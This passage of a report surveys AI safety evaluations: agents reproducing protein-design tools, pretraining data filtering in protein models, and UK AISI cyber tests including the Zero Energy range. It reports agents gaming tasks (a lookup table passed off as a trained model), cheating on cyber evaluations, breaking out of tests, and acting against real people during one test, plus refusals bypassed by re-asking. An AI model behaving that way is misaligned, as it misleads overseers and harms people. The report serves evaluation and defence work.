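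No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it returned known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model to generate them. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, but nearly all of their proteins lacked a type of structure common in nature. The time limit may partly explain the failure, since RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it for 12 hours.

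The agents might also have remembered published code from training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN but only 3 of 24 at the commercial tool, whose code has never been public. The commercial tool's result is therefore more worrying, even though it was the simplest of the three tools and the test covered only part of what it does. Keeping code private seems to give limited protection once an agent has a description of the tool and suitable data.

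The other study tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data can safeguard open-weight models. AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, had earlier found that in language models this was more than ten times as effective at resisting later tampering as defences added after training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tried the method on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes with and without proteins from viruses.

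Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The effect was larger in larger models. Most of it came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor measure of how well the filter works for other viruses.

But further training on the missing proteins restored the filtered models' performance almost completely, and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in a language model from earlier work would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. They tested only one type of model, and they measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

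In both studies the researchers supplied the data, and both groups suggest controlling access to such data as a further safeguard. The filtering results give some support for this, because models trained without data on a family of viruses mostly failed to learn about it from data on other families. Access controls may come too late for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are already public.

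## What AISI's cyber tests found

AISI measures cyber capability with capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle that a model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out an attack with many steps. Neither test compares people who have a model with people who don't, so neither measures uplift directly.

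However, the gap between capability and uplift is narrower for cyber attacks than for biological ones. A novice with a good biological protocol still has to do the laboratory work, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a cyber attack itself. Its user mainly needs a target, access to the model and a way round its safeguards.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a typical challenge, the model can reach the hidden text (the "flag") only by doing something difficult, such as exploiting a flaw in a server. Because the flag is fixed, a program can check the answer, which avoids the disagreements between graders that affected AISI's biology questions. But each puzzle is self-contained and built to have a solution. A real attacker doesn't know where the weakness is, or whether there is one, and has to avoid being noticed while looking.

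In May 2024 AISI gave the five models from its biology and chemistry tests 83 challenges written for high-school students and 12 for university students. The models could write and run code, and they passed a challenge if they solved it in any of three attempts. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university ones they could sometimes work out what a program did without seeing its source code, but they made no progress on other kinds of problem. These challenges were public, so the models might have seen the solutions in training. To check, AISI wrote ten private challenges, and the models did about as well on them.

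AISI now sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses four levels: people with a technical background but little security knowledge, apprentices (one to three years in cyber security), practitioners (three to ten years) and experts (more than ten years). According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

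Models then improved quickly at the expert level. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level challenges and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to gentic.news. Scores at this level may be less stable than at lower levels because AISI has few expert tasks. Only eight of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time are expert-level.

### Time horizons

A time horizon turns these results into a length of task. AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It then runs the model on all the tasks and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The method comes from METR, which assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

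p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert 15 minutes and at 20% of tasks that take four hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may need much more or less time.

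In the Trends Report, AISI found that the horizon for cyber tasks had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that the horizon doubled about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, gave a faster rate. AISI had calculated in February that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9-fold a year. Over two years, the older rate gives an eightfold increase and the newer one about a 34-fold increase.

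The newer rate uses a stricter standard, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. This doesn't explain the faster doubling, because the earlier estimate was eight months at either standard. The faster doubling doesn't depend on any single model either, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

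The task times are less reliable. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of them.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. When a model almost never fails, the curve can't show at what task length it would start to fail. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. The 4.7-month rate is therefore the last one with good support, and it describes models released before April 2026.

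### Computing budgets and cheating

Scores also depend on how much computing the model may use. When AISI measures time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It also uses a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run tools. These choices keep old and new results comparable but understate what models can do. Without the token limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long task every time, and overall success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

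Recent models benefit most from a larger token budget, so tests with a fixed limit probably also understate the growth in capability. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. A criminal group would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. An attempt at a cyber range with 100 million tokens cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

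Cheating can make the scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Checking only the flag doesn't show whether the model exploited the intended weakness or found the flag some other way, for example in a file that the testers had left readable, so someone has to read the record of what the model did. Even then it isn't obvious how to count the result, because breaking out of a test can take real hacking skill, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

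AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of AISI's cyber tests. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until about the end of September.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges test whether a model can keep an attack going. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system.

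Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network. Their builders planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a sequence, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so it doesn't need to avoid detection.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then tested a later checkpoint, a version from further on in the model's development. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts by AISI's count, although some earlier news reports give two.

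Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the later version had improved. Anyone who relied on the April test would have underestimated that version, which still had the same name.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review its security design. Nobody planted an attack path in it. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover one by itself.

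*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have a separate installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and security software runs on the machines.

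The model started on a computer with common hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no password for it. AISI told the model to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research system and gave it no further guidance. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026:

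| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

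The small sample hardly matters here, because 12 successes in 12 runs would be surprising unless GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range was above about 78%. The models also succeeded in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

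- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.
- The network had automatic security software but no security team, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored password hashes, because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
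- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's setup let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network.

The router mistake is the most serious flaw in the test. It let the models reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems, but weak evidence that they could have got there from outside. The mistake can't fully explain the models' successes, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

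Other features made the attack harder, or at least different. The range had no real users to deceive, none of the forgotten old systems that many companies still run, and no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. AISI thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the results. As Zorz notes, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

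AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model can meet this threshold by devising new attack strategies against hardened targets and carrying them out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of this, but it is only one target, and the router mistake made it less hardened than AISI intended.

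Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Its paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's and Irregular's findings may well both be right, because they used different targets and evasion matters little on a range where nobody responds to an intrusion. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which should help to show how much such defenders matter.

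### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards on commercial models protect less once a similarly capable open-weight model exists, because users can remove the open-weight model's safeguards. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with about the same score and comparing release dates. The lag was four to seven months in its July 2026 study, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

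The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a range that Mythos Preview had solved in April, it typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. That was only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 got, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The true lag may also be slightly shorter, because AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

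Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A 100-million-token attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. This is only a rough guide, since AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

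### NCSC's response

NCSC responded on the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. Peter Haigh wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. In May 2025, NCSC had still thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

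The advice is sensible, but Zero Energy doesn't show how well it would work. The router mistake let the models bypass the outer defences that a smaller internet presence would strengthen, and the machines were missing recent updates. Updates don't protect against zero-days, and the Astra models could do original security research.

Attacks that are already happening are a better argument for the advice. A week earlier, NCSC had reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise partly to cheap, capable open models, and none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Faster updates and fewer exposed systems would help against such attacks, even if they would not stop a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.
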